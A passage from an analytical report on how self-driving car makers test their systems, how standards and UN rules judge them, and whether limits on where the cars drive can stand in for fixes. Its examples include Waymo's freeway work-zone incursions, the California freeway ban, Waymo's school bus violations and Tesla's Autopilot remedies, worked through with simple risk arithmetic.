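Makers of driving systems usually combine several kinds of test. In 2021, The Gradient's *Are Self-Driving Cars Really Safer Than Human Drivers?* described how Waymo tried scenarios in a simulator and on a 113-acre closed course in California before testing on public streets with a safety driver. When a safety driver took over, Waymo could recreate the moment in simulation to see whether the car would otherwise have crashed.

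Simulation is the only way to run millions of variants, but it tests only the parts of the car it includes. In a basic simulator, the driving software receives a list of the objects around it, with their exact positions. This can test whether the car brakes early enough, but it can't reveal that flashing lights confuse the camera, because it skips the camera. To find that failure, engineers need a simulator that produces realistic images and sensor readings, including glare, and runs the car's real detection software on them.

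Makers can test a car on a track with real sensors in real darkness, and with a real fire engine if they borrow one. Feldman and colleagues showed, without a fire engine, how emergency lights disrupt detection. But a track has little traffic and few unexpected events. The most dangerous runs also need dummies, because nobody will let a car approach a real fire crew at 67 mph.

Supervised road driving can reveal situations that testers did not anticipate, but each one comes up rarely, and the safety driver often intervenes before anyone knows how the car would have coped. Monitoring after release covers far more miles than the other methods, but it is also the only one in which there may be nobody in the car who can intervene to protect people at the scene.

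Engineers can also use models to calculate what they can't observe. Popov and colleagues modeled a drive in which the car moves between eight states, defined by whether it is at an intersection, whether it is going fast and whether it has to brake for a hazard. The car may detect a hazard at once, detect it late or overlook it, and an overlooked hazard can end in a crash or resolve itself. The researchers took the rates of most of these changes from recordings of human driving. In the model, an overlooked hazard at high speed between intersections lasts 0.8 seconds on average before the car detects it or crashes.

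The model shows how strongly risk can vary between conditions within one operational design domain. But one of its inputs is how often the car overlooks hazards, and a rate measured in ordinary traffic would be far too low for emergency scenes if the lights that mark the hazard also disrupt the camera. Someone has to test how those lights affect detection before the model can include the effect.

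### What standards and type approval ask for

Several standards describe how makers should organise this work without prescribing a fixed list of tests. ISO 34502, published in 2022, sets out a procedure for scenario-based evaluation. Under ISO 21448, makers are expected to reduce the danger from known scenarios and search for unknown ones. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. Koopman was the main author of its first version.

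The Gradient objected that developers following ISO 21448 and UL 4600 list and test known edge cases but not unknown ones. All testing has this limit, since a situation is no longer unknown once somebody writes a test for it. The objection hardly matters for known failures. For example, a maker that follows either standard should add parked fire engines to its list of edge cases as soon as any of its cars hits one.

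The January 2023 version of Regulation 157 requires the system to obey traffic rules, including those on emergency vehicles, and to be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle at any speed at which it may operate. In the compulsory track tests, the car has to avoid a passenger car, a motorcycle, a pedestrian, a blocked lane and several obstacles in a row. Another compulsory test uses a stationary obstacle that appears when the vehicle ahead swerves.

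This scenario closely resembles the Culver City crash, but it doesn't include a fire engine. The compulsory obstacles are in the centre of the lane, and none of them has flashing lights or sits at an angle. Emergency vehicles appear only in a list of extra scenarios, which also includes service personnel directing traffic. The approval authority assesses these scenarios if it considers this justified, and it may accept suitable documents instead of a test. The regulation also lists an approaching emergency vehicle as an event that may require the system to hand over to the driver, which a driverless car can't do.

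The EU adopted rules for fully automated vehicles in 2022, initially covering up to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. China published a national standard for track tests of automated driving functions the same year.

On June 24, 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum went beyond lane-keeping systems and adopted the first international regulation for driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the rules include common safety requirements and a shared method for validating the vehicles. The rules come in two forms, a UN regulation and a global technical regulation, to suit countries with different approval systems.

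The new rules rely less on fixed tests than Regulation 157 does. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) quotes a meeting report that describes the rules as relying more on the maker's safety management, safety case and monitoring in service than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". Makers still have to test, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the global technical regulation as requiring virtual, track and real-world testing, along with reporting after deployment.

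Under the new rules, an assessor reviews the maker's safety case, an approach that suits an endless list of situations. While reviewing the draft, experts considered a proposal to count animals as road users, and some asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. No fixed set of tests could settle every question of that kind. But a compulsory test ensures that its scenario is checked, whereas an assessor has to notice if a safety case covers a scenario too briefly, such as fire engines parked at an angle.

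Much will depend on the guidance about what evidence assessors should expect. That guidance was still a draft in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), with a refined version due before the UN working party in September 2026. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, which represents motoring clubs and governs motor sport, welcomed the rules as the beginning of an evolving framework, not as definitive validation of the technology. That caution is fair, because a maker can satisfy a process-based rule and still have missed something.

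### Making rare events happen more often

Even a simulator wastes most of its time if it reproduces ordinary traffic. In *importance sampling*, engineers make it produce dangerous conditions more often than they occur on the road, then correct for the exaggeration. If P(x) is how likely conditions x are in real traffic and Q(x) is how likely they are in the simulator, the estimated crash probability after n runs is

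p ≈ (1/n) × Σ cᵢ × P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)

where cᵢ is 1 if run i ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. A crash in conditions that the simulator made 5,000 times too common counts for only one 5,000th of a crash.

If one cut-out in 10,000 reveals a stationary vehicle in bad conditions, and the car hits it in a fifth of those cases, the real crash rate is one in 50,000 cut-outs. Engineers who copied real traffic would need 5 million runs to see about 100 crashes. If they include the dangerous case in half the runs, they need only 1,000. They then weight each crash by the case's frequency in real traffic divided by its frequency in the test, which is 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The estimated crash rate is 100 × 0.0002/1,000, the same one in 50,000.

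The method works well when engineers already know roughly where the danger is. In this example, each of the 500 ordinary runs has a weight of about 2, so one unexpected crash among them would raise the estimate a hundredfold. If that crash never came up in those runs, the engineers would report an estimate that was far too low.

It also becomes less reliable as the number of varying conditions grows. Liu and Feng point out that its variance can grow exponentially with that number, which is why most such tests cover only short stretches of driving with a few other road users. For example, suppose there are ten independent conditions, each risky 10% of the time in reality and 50% of the time in the simulator. If the car's failures are unrelated to these conditions, a million simulated runs provide only about as much information as 7,000 ordinary ones. With 50 such conditions, a million runs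 would provide less information than one ordinary run.

In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, Feng, Liu and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by removing uneventful moments from the training data. They used the rest to teach simulated drivers when to make a dangerous move, and reported that this made testing between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster. This is a large gain for testing crashes caused by other drivers' manoeuvres, but it helps less with the stationary fire engine unless the simulation also varies what the car's sensors detect.

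Engineers developed *adaptive stress testing* for aircraft collision avoidance. Applied to driving, it looks for the most probable way for a car to crash. A search program controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as sensor noise or another driver's swerve. It earns a reward for causing a crash and loses points for using unlikely disturbances. The result is an example of a failure rather than a crash rate. The example may be more useful to a maker trying to discover failures before release, because engineers can start fixing the problem.

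Developers have also begun to generate test scenes. In early 2026 Waymo presented a model that produces camera and lidar data for events its cars have hardly ever encountered, such as a tornado. In principle, such a model could show a fire engine at any angle and under any pattern of lights. But a model trained on few images of fire engines at night may get the glare wrong, and the car would then be tested on unrealistic scenes. A developer would have to compare some generated scenes with real recordings before relying on the others.

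### How much a pass proves

Simulators can misrepresent how people behave as well as how light does, and Liu and Feng note that errors in modelling other road users' behaviour make simulated tests less realistic. If every simulated SUV ahead of the car signals and moves out early to avoid a fire engine, the car will always have time to stop. Real drivers sometimes notice the fire engine at the last moment, particularly if they are looking at their phones.

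Makers can also tune a system to the test. When Zenzic (2022), a British organisation set up by government and industry to support self-driving vehicles, planned a trial rating scheme, it chose the cut-out and cut-in scenarios. Both were technically demanding, easy for the public to understand, and already part of Regulation 157 and the Euro NCAP programme. Using them also meant less work for makers that already ran similar tests for other purposes. The choice was practical, but those makers are least likely to learn anything new from a test they already know.

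Regulation 157 limits how far a maker can tune a system to the test. The authority chooses the speeds, distances and other values, and the requirements apply to every combination within the system's design limits. The maker therefore can't prepare for one particular run, but it can still prepare for a passenger car in the centre of the lane.

Passing some runs is also weaker evidence about the rest than it seems. If a car passes all of 300 runs picked at random from the ranges, then by the rule of three it would probably fail fewer than 1% of all the variants. But that could still be nearly 98,000 of the 9.8 million variants, and they may all involve darkness and flashing lights. The estimate also doesn't apply to anything outside the ranges. If every run used a passenger car as the obstacle, 300 passes would be almost no evidence of how the system responds to fire engines.

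Well-chosen test runs find rare failures more efficiently than random ones. Suppose a failure appears only when three of the ten items have particular values, each of which comes up in one run in ten. A thousand random runs would have a 37% chance of missing it. If each item has five possible values, a few hundred chosen runs can include every combination of values for any three items. This greatly reduces the number of runs needed, provided that the list includes the right items and the car fails reliably when those values occur together.

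### What a maker could find before release

The fire engine failure was easily foreseeable by this test, since Euro NCAP was staging cut-outs by 2018 and Tesla's manual already warned about them. Finding such a failure need not take long either. Suppose all the invented system's crashes at emergency scenes happen in the worst 2% of scenes, which combine darkness, flashing lights and a late swerve by the vehicle ahead. The system would then crash at one in 40 of these worst scenes. Staging them 120 times, which would take six days on a track at 20 runs a day, would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one crash.

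Stopped school buses are equally foreseeable. Waymo's failure came with a new software release, so a test that the old software had passed would have to be repeated on the new version. Simulation makes repeat tests inexpensive, so a maker can reasonably run its whole collection of scenarios before every release. Waymo's fault lay in predicting what other road users would do, so whether these tests would have exposed it depends on how realistically the simulated buses and children behaved.

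The case of the car that lost track of a traffic officer is harder to anticipate. Both of its elements, a person directing traffic and a blocked view, are familiar. A list of 100 familiar elements contains 4,950 pairs, which a maker could simulate, and 161,700 groups of three, which a large company could probably simulate too. But the failure also depended on the order of events, since the car behaved correctly until it lost sight of the officer. It seems fair to expect a maker to test whether its car retains an instruction, but not to think of every sequence in which memory might matter.

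Koopman wants makers to look for the edge cases they can anticipate, and to fix others the first time they appear instead of waiting for an embarrassing news story. A maker may therefore have a good excuse for the first crash of an unusual kind. It has a much weaker excuse for the second, because it can use the recording of the first to recreate the scene in simulation within days and vary the details.

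## Whether limits on where and when a system drives can replace a fix

A maker may need months to fix a failure, even if it can recreate it in simulation within days. In the meantime, it can narrow the system's operational design domain (the conditions in which the system is allowed to drive) so that its cars meet the situation less often or not at all. For example, a car that never uses freeways can't drive into a closed freeway lane. If such limits always prevented the failure, the maker could put off the fix indefinitely.

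### How makers define and enforce a domain

SAE International's standard lets makers describe their systems' domains in their own way. ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, gives them a shared vocabulary for the road and its surroundings, the weather and light, and the traffic, including the car's own speed. An engineer could use it to limit a system to divided freeways on the company's map, at up to 65 mph, in no more than light rain, and with no roadworks. The engineer could exclude emergency scenes from the written description just as easily, since the vocabulary also covers special vehicles such as ambulances.

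Before a trip, a driverless car's route planner leaves out every road the company hasn't approved. In California, Waymo also needs approval from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which accepted a larger domain on November 21, 2025, including a new area in the north of the state, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*. The operator can also hold cars back when a storm is coming. During the trip, the car's sensors check rain, light and visibility, and if conditions go outside the limits, the car must leave the road or reach a minimal risk condition.

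UN Regulation 157, the rule for lane-keeping systems, separates events that can be known in advance, such as the end of the motorway, from events that can't, such as roadworks or an approaching emergency vehicle. In both cases the system prompts the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, it normally waits at least ten seconds before it begins to stop the car. At 67 mph the car covers 300 metres in that time, so a system that relies on this handover has to recognise roadworks from a long way off.

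### Tesla and the roads Autopilot was meant for

Driver assistance systems are often designed for particular conditions but not restricted to them. Tesla's manual described Autopilot's steering feature as intended for limited-access highways, but the car in the 2016 Florida crash was on a highway that trucks could cross. In 2017 the NTSB advised six carmakers to add safeguards that would restrict their systems to the conditions they were designed for.

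In March 2019 another Tesla on Autopilot drove under a truck crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. Tesla told investigators that such limits don't apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver decides where the system is suitable to use. The NTSB disagreed, and in 2020 it named Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot as a contributing cause of the crash. It repeated the advice that year after investigating a fatal crash in Mountain View, California. In 2021 its chair, Jennifer Homendy, wrote to Elon Musk to press the point again.

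SAE's levels don't require a Level 2 system to enforce its own limits, as Tesla correctly said, but that is a poor reason not to enforce them. Tesla had told drivers which roads the feature was for, and its cars could distinguish road types well enough for a 2016 update to cap the feature's speed on residential streets. The December 2023 recall added checks for drivers who used the feature away from controlled-access highways, but still let them use it on those other roads.

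Limiting Autopilot to the highways it was meant for, as the NTSB advised, would probably have prevented some crashes with crossing trucks, but not crashes into fire engines parked on those highways, where all 16 crashes in NHTSA's investigation happened. Ford restricts hands-free driving with BlueCruise to highways it has mapped, but both fatal BlueCruise crashes happened on freeways.

### What a map can't exclude

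A manufacturer can keep its system off a type of road, but a crash scene can appear on any road. To avoid the scene, the car has to detect it or be alerted to it.

| Condition to exclude | How the operator or the car can know | Does it take the ability the system may lack? |
|---|---|---|
| Freeways | Map | No |
| Night driving | Clock | No |
| Storms | Forecast, rain sensor | No |
| Planned lane closures | Notices from the road agency | No, if the notices are complete and the crew keeps to them |
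| Flooded lanes | Forecast, map of low-lying roads, the car's sensors | Partly |
| A crash two minutes old | The car's sensors | Yes, until somebody reports it |

The last row describes the problem with using limits against the fire engine failure. Over 100 million miles, the invented system passes 10,000 emergency scenes and has an injury crash at five of them. Suppose its maker excludes emergency scenes from the domain, and the car recognises 95% of them early enough to turn off or stop safely. The crashes are likely to be concentrated at the 500 scenes that the car doesn't recognise in time, since a car that has recognised a parked fire engine seldom drives into it. If all five happen there, the limit prevents none of them. If they were spread evenly over all 10,000 scenes, it would prevent nearly all of them.

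Information from outside the car doesn't depend on the car's own detection. If dispatchers sent the operator the locations of 60% of emergency scenes before its cars arrived, and those scenes were as dangerous as the rest, the five crashes would fall to two. This wouldn't cover the first minutes after a crash, which may be among the most dangerous because nobody has put out cones yet.

To keep out of a scene, a car only has to detect that something is wrong, which ought to be easier than understanding the scene. It could slow down for any cone or flashing light without identifying what the people there are doing. This makes this kind of limit more useful than the worst case suggests, but it doesn't help when glare hides the vehicle and its lights from the detection software, or when the software treats a coned-off lane as open.

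The car also needs somewhere safe to go when it reaches one of its limits. If fog forms on a freeway, it may be able to take the next exit. But if it detects a work zone only after entering it, it has workers in front of it and traffic beside it, and stopping there may be only slightly better than driving on.

### Waymo's cars on the freeway

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. On April 11, 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone, and five more such events occurred on April 19. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed, the company's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how it learned of closures and responded to them.

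That helped with planned and announced closures. But on May 18, seven Waymos in the Bay Area drove between cones into active work lanes. Waymo said its software had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. That month, Elliot Slade was riding in a Waymo that drove through a construction zone with police in pursuit. He told CBS News he had thought he and his fiancée were going to die (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

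Waymo stopped freeway rides in all four areas that then had them, including Miami. On June 8 its Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 cars. The new software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them priority over other hazards and slow the car when it might already be inside one. Waymo also made it easier for remote workers to help a car that had entered a zone. The company began installing the software on June 16 and resumed some freeway driving on June 25. Public freeway rides resumed on July 29, starting in Phoenix, as Engadget reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). In September Waymo added freeways in Austin.

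The incursions started again in the autumn. Waymo counted eight between October 1 and November 6, according to Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026). The state later singled out two of them, and The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* gives their dates. On November 5, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were running a traffic break, holding back traffic in all lanes. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked that too, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

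On November 6, Waymo narrowed what it calls the approved scope of operation to reduce its cars' exposure to closed freeway lanes. On November 9, three more cars entered lanes that a road crew had closed with cones. Boursorama's *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*, a French version of a Reuters report, reported a total of 11 incidents since October 1.

Three days is too short to tell whether the new limit reduced incursions, but it didn't stop them. If it relied on notices of planned closures, a missing or outdated notice would have been enough to let a car into a closed lane. The complete freeway pauses worked because a car needs only a map to follow them. Each time Waymo tried a narrower limit, which depended on a person or system identifying the closed lanes, more cars entered them.

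The cars also tended to enter closures in groups, with five events on one day in April, seven in May and three on each of two days in November. Where several cars reached the same closure one after another, Waymo could have barred the later ones from that stretch as soon as the first entered. But it would have had to notice the first entry quickly, and a car that hasn't recognised a closure can't report it.

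### California's order

On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, for both service and testing. It called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people and equipment were at work. In *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman told KQED that the latest incidents had come after "prior restrictions and corrective actions". The DMV had let Waymo try to solve the problem with narrower measures, then stopped relying on them.

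A department that approves where and when a company's cars may drive can also withdraw part of that approval, so it doesn't have to choose between issuing a warning and stopping the company from driving altogether. After the freeway ban, Waymo kept driving on city streets, with more than 1,000 cars in Los Angeles alone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. Waymo said it would go on testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, so its engineers could still collect data on closed lanes. The order stays in force until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road.

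Waymo then stopped freeway driving in its other markets as well. On November 19 it filed the new recall for closed lanes, which covered 4,488 cars and included the sixth-generation vehicles that the June recall had left out. Until Waymo has a software fix, keeping its cars off freeways is the only protection road workers have from this failure.

### Floodwater

Waymo had used limits in a similar way in the spring. On April 20 one of its empty cars came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, slowed down and kept going. Waymo tightened its weather limits and changed its maps the same day, and four days later it decided to recall 3,791 cars.

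Limits should work better for flooded roads than for closed lanes, because storms are forecast and water collects in the same low places. The car had also recognised the hazard but lacked a suitable response. Even so, the first limits seem to have been too narrow. CBS News reported that Waymo suspended service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

NHTSA didn't accept the limits as a remedy either. When it acknowledged the recall, it marked the remedy as not supplied and told Waymo to file an amended report describing one. The agency was content for Waymo to keep its cars away from floods while it worked on a remedy, but it still expected Waymo to produce a car that could handle a flood.

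### The limit that Waymo declined

In late 2025, the Austin school district asked Waymo to accept a much smaller restriction. The cars would stay away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the company could ensure that they would not illegally pass stopped buses. Waymo refused, and Axios reported that the company considered its software update sufficient.

This limit would have been easy to enforce, since a school's address and timetable are public and the car wouldn't have needed to recognise anything. It would also have restricted driving fairly little. If it applied for four hours on each of 180 school days, it would cover 720 hours, or about 8% of the year, and only on streets near schools.

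It is less clear whether this limit would have worked. School buses pick up children all over a city, so a car that avoided schools could still encounter a bus with its stop arm out elsewhere. Avoiding every bus route would have closed much of Austin to the cars for part of the day. A better version might have used the district's route data to keep cars off each street for the few minutes when a bus was due, but late buses could have made this unreliable.

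Waymo could also point out that the condition for lifting the limit was very strict, since nobody can ensure that a driver, human or automated, will never break a law. The company had left the freeways in May when it had no fix, and kept driving near Austin's schools when it thought it had one. This policy is consistent, but it makes the limit depend on the maker's confidence in its own software. A school district can only request a limit, but if the request had come from an agency with the DMV's powers, Waymo would have had to prove that the update worked before continuing.

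### What a limit costs

A restriction takes effect as soon as the operator sends it out, while engineers must write and test a fix. But people will still make the trips. Some will drive or call a taxi, and others will take the same robotaxi by a slower route, as eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* described in June. The added time can be significant, since *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* reports that Waymo's freeway service in the Bay Area cut ride times by as much as half. Moving trips to city streets also carries risk, even with the same car, because streets have more junctions and pedestrians than freeways.

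Counting only injury crashes, a freeway ban reduces harm when

f × h > m × (a − s)

where f is the number of incursions a month without the ban, h is the chance that an incursion injures somebody, and m is the number of freeway miles given up, in millions. The injury crash rate of whatever replaces those miles is a, and s is the system's own rate on freeways, leaving the incursions out.

The 11 incursions between October 1 and November 9 average about eight a month. Suppose the ban displaces 2 million miles a month, the system has 0.2 injury crashes per million freeway miles, and the replacement trips have 0.7, which is close to Waymo's actual rate on city streets. The ban would then cause 2 × (0.7 − 0.2), or one extra injury crash a month. It would be worthwhile if more than one in eight incursions would have injured somebody.

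One injury in every eight incursions sounds high for a failure that has hurt nobody so far. But even at that rate, there would be a 23% chance of 11 incursions in a row without an injury, so the clean record is only weak evidence that the rate is lower. The evidence is weaker still if several cars entered the same closure, because their outcomes are then not independent. Injuries here may also be more serious, since a car travelling at speed through a work zone may hit people on foot. However, I invented three of the five inputs, and changing them could easily reverse the answer.

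A limit by time of day might keep most of the benefit while restricting fewer trips. Road crews do much of their lane-closure work at night, so a ban on night-time freeway driving would avoid many closures and leave most daytime trips unaffected. The car would need only a clock and a map to follow the ban, but the ban would not help with daytime traffic breaks or crashes.

A temporary limit can also become permanent, because a maker that loses few customers to it has little reason to finish the fix. This does no harm when the excluded situation is rare and the limit reliably keeps the cars out of it. For example, a shuttle on a military base may never need to handle snow. It does more harm when human drivers keep crashing in places where the safer cars no longer drive, or when the cars still meet the excluded situation and the maker has stopped working on the fault.

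In October 2023 the California DMV suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Cruise never carried passengers in driverless cars in the state again, and General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024. Cost played a large part in that decision, and the DMV had also accused Cruise of withholding information, so the suspension alone didn't end the company. Still, a company can run out of money or give up before it satisfies a regulator.

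How long Waymo's ban lasts will depend on what the DMV accepts as proof. At the invented mileage, eight incursions a month is four per million miles. By the rule of three, Waymo would need about 7.5 million freeway miles without an incursion to show by driving alone that the rate had fallen by 90%. If its supervised cars covered half a million miles a month, that would take 15 months. Waymo could show the drop much faster by staging closures on a track and in simulation, if the DMV trusted the results.

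### How the three positions judge the order

Someone who judges driving systems by the overall crash record can't simply cite Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes against the order, because that figure leaves out freeways. They would have to compare the expected harm from incursions with the harm from the displaced trips, and nobody outside Waymo has good figures for either. On this view, a short ban is easy to defend while somebody works out those figures, but it becomes hard to defend once they show that it causes more harm than it prevents, even if a few cars still enter closed lanes.

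Koopman's thresholds lead to something close to what the DMV did. The department cited a recurring failure and the workers exposed to it, without asking whether Waymos were safer than human drivers. The order also suggests a way to answer the objection that his approach would take the whole fleet off the road over an unresolved defect. If the cars are kept off freeways, the closed-lane defect no longer affects how they drive, and they can keep serving city streets. But police officers also direct traffic on city streets, and fire engines park there, so anyone who applies the thresholds strictly would have to ask whether the order went far enough.

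On the middle position, a limit is another precaution, which the maker must take if its burden is reasonable for the harm it prevents. Waymo's first, narrower restrictions were reasonable to try in April. By November they had failed more than once, and a complete freeway ban was the least burdensome measure that Waymo could be confident would work. The Austin request is harder to justify refusing on this view than on the others, because the burden was so small, unless Waymo had good evidence that its update had already solved the problem. The freeway ban doesn't end Waymo's duty to fix the software. With the ban in place, a fix would prevent almost no further harm to road workers, but it would also give passengers their faster trips back, and that benefit counts towards what Waymo should be willing to spend on it.

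## Whether fixes hold, and what they cost

Keeping cars off freeways gives engineers time to write a fix, but the fix may not work. Eight weeks after the first school bus incident it knew of, Waymo had a fix on every car. A year later, NHTSA was investigating why the cars had kept passing stopped school buses.

### How the school bus failure began

Waymo designed its cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. According to its recall report to NHTSA, this feature began causing violations when combined with a software release dated August 20, 2025, which changed how the cars predict what other road users intend. Waymo had deployed the release widely by mid-September. A car running it might stop for a school bus, wrongly conclude that it was blocking the bus, and drive on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo says the older feature had not caused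 this behaviour before.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car in Atlanta that came from a side street on the bus's right on September 22 and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus and down the other side, passing close to children who were getting off. The agency opened its investigation on October 17 based on a single media report. It reasoned that a fleet driving two million miles a week had very probably done the same thing before. Atlanta's schools had reported six such cases since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025).

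Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, while studying a rise in these events. On October 30 a company committee approved a hotfix, an update sent out ahead of the normal schedule, and Waymo installed it in stages between November 5 and 17. The new software was supposed to make the cars prioritize staying still for a bus with active signals over getting out of its way. On November 24 Topka asked whether Waymo planned to file a recall for any fix it had made. Waymo decided on December 2 to file one and did so on December 10. The recall covered 3,067 cars, all of which already had the update.

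### What happened after the update

Austin's school district has cameras on all 519 buses. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that Waymo told the district on November 5 that the updates were in place. On November 20 the district's lawyer replied that there had been five more violations and that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". But Waymo only began installing the hotfix on November 5, so some of the cars involved may still have had the old software.

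The later violations are harder to excuse. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses of different makes and a parking lot, and the company tested two cars there for four hours. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, said two or three more violations followed. By mid-January the total had reached 24 in Austin and nine in Atlanta, according to Education Week (2026).

One of the January violations had a different cause. On the morning of January 12, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus. It then asked a remote worker in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) recounts that five other vehicles also passed the bus. Nobody was hurt,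 and the NTSB is still investigating this and the other Austin incidents. The car had done what Yoshida and Koopman suggested for a car that can't handle a situation, which is to stop and call a person.

The recall may have dealt with only one of several causes. Austin and Atlanta had documented 25 passes by early December, but Waymo linked only 12 citations to the defect. Some passes may not have led to a citation, which would explain part of the gap but not why Atlanta's cases began in May, three months before the faulty release.

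On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened its recall query into 2,895 cars. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), an article on a small news site, says that the agency's filing withholds the total number of incidents as confidential. The agency states that most incidents came after the remedy, but without the total and the dates it is hard to tell whether the rate fell, because the period after the remedy was much longer than the two months before it when the faulty release was in wide use.

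Austin's school district counted 19 violations in about 13 weeks of school up to November 20, or about 1.5 a week, and five more in the next four and a half weeks of school, or about 1.1 a week. If the update had changed nothing, there would still have been about a 40% chance of five or fewer violations in the second period. Waymo was also adding cars nationally, which could have hidden some improvement.

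According to The Straits Times, Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. If correct, this is strong evidence that something worked. Buses ran for roughly 20 weeks between the end of March and early November. By the rule of three, no citations in that time suggests a rate below 0.15 a week in Austin, at least 85% lower than one a week. But many districts may have no cameras, and an unrecorded pass leads to no citation. The November update alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, since cars that had it were still passing buses in January.

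### Were human drivers worse?

Waymo's claim that its updated cars handle school buses better than human drivers sets a low standard. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reported that Austin's school district had mailed more than 6,700 citations since August. Waymo's 19 violations were about 0.3% of that total. Its cars were already doing better than human drivers before the fix if they made up more than 0.3% of the vehicles that met stopped buses, and worse if they made up less. Nobody can check Waymo's claim without knowing that share.

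Assistant Chief Pickford of the district's police made a different comparison, saying in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* that about 98% of people who received a violation in the first semester did not receive a second. This is weak evidence for the implied claim that people learn and Waymo doesn't, because a second violation is unlikely anyway. If the city has half a million drivers and 6,700 violations fall on them at random, only about 1.3% of drivers get one. Nearly all offenders would then avoid a second even if the first had taught them nothing.

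The drop in the district's yearly total is better evidence that people learn. The total fell from between 10,000 and 12,000 to a little over 7,000 after the district installed the current cameras, which Hafezizadeh attributes to fewer repeat offenders.

### Tesla's remedies for Autopilot

Tesla tried twice to fix Autopilot's trouble with emergency vehicles, once by changing what the car detects and once by changing how it supervises the driver. In September 2021, a month after NHTSA began investigating the crashes, Tesla sent its cars an update that was meant to recognise flashing emergency lights in the dark, warn the driver and slow down. Tesla did not file a recall, and in October the agency asked it to justify not doing so. An update can prevent just as many crashes without a recall, but a recall puts the defect on record, and outsiders need that information to judge whether the maker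 has fixed it.

The December 2023 recall of about two million Teslas dealt with driver supervision and covered every version of the company's steering feature up to the remedy. NHTSA summarised the defect as controls whose "prominence and scope" might not be enough to prevent misuse. In April 2024, the agency closed its investigation and opened a recall query into the remedy. Some cars with the update had crashed, and the agency's first tests of updated cars had also raised concerns. Part of the remedy required owners to opt in, and drivers could easily reverse it. The query was still open in the autumn of 2025.

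It would take years to tell from crash counts alone whether a remedy worked. Twelve of the 16 crashes at emergency scenes came after January 2020, which is about five a year up to June 2022, when NHTSA upgraded its investigation. If a remedy halved that rate, there would be about 10 crashes over four years instead of 20. Even then, there would be about a one in five chance that the count was too high to rule out luck as the explanation.

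### Why a repair is hard to confirm

In ordinary software, an engineer can often find the faulty line, correct it and show that the error is gone. Much of a driving system consists of learned models, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers adjusted during training to fit examples. An error such as misjudging a school bus does not come from any single number, so engineers typically add examples of the failure and retrain the model, which also changes numbers that the car uses in other situations.

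Waymo's fix, as its report describes it, seems more like a rule to stay stopped for a bus with active signals. Such a rule works only if the car recognizes the bus and its signals. On January 12 the car could not identify them with confidence, and the wrong answer it received removed the reason to stay stopped.

The failure also covers a region of situations, and a test may sample only part of it. The Atlanta car approached from a side street, while the Austin car faced the bus on a five-lane road and other drivers passed the bus while it waited. A parking lot reproduces little of this. Even if it did, a four-hour test would be short. Suppose the cars pass one stopped bus in every 500 they meet, and the two cars managed 100 runs between them. The chance of seeing no failure at all would be

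(1 − 1/500)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 82%

To show with 95% confidence that a fix has cut a failure by 90%, an operator needs about

n = 3 / (0.1 × r) = 30 / r

encounters in a row without a failure, where r is the old failure rate per encounter. The next table uses invented rates. It assumes that the cars meet 500 stopped school buses a week in one city, and that a fleet driving 4 million miles a week meets 400 emergency scenes.

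| What the operator counts | Old rate | Clean encounters needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a stopped school bus | 1 in 500 | 15,000 | 30 weeks of school |
| Injury crash at an emergency scene | 1 in 2,000 | 60,000 | Almost 3 years |
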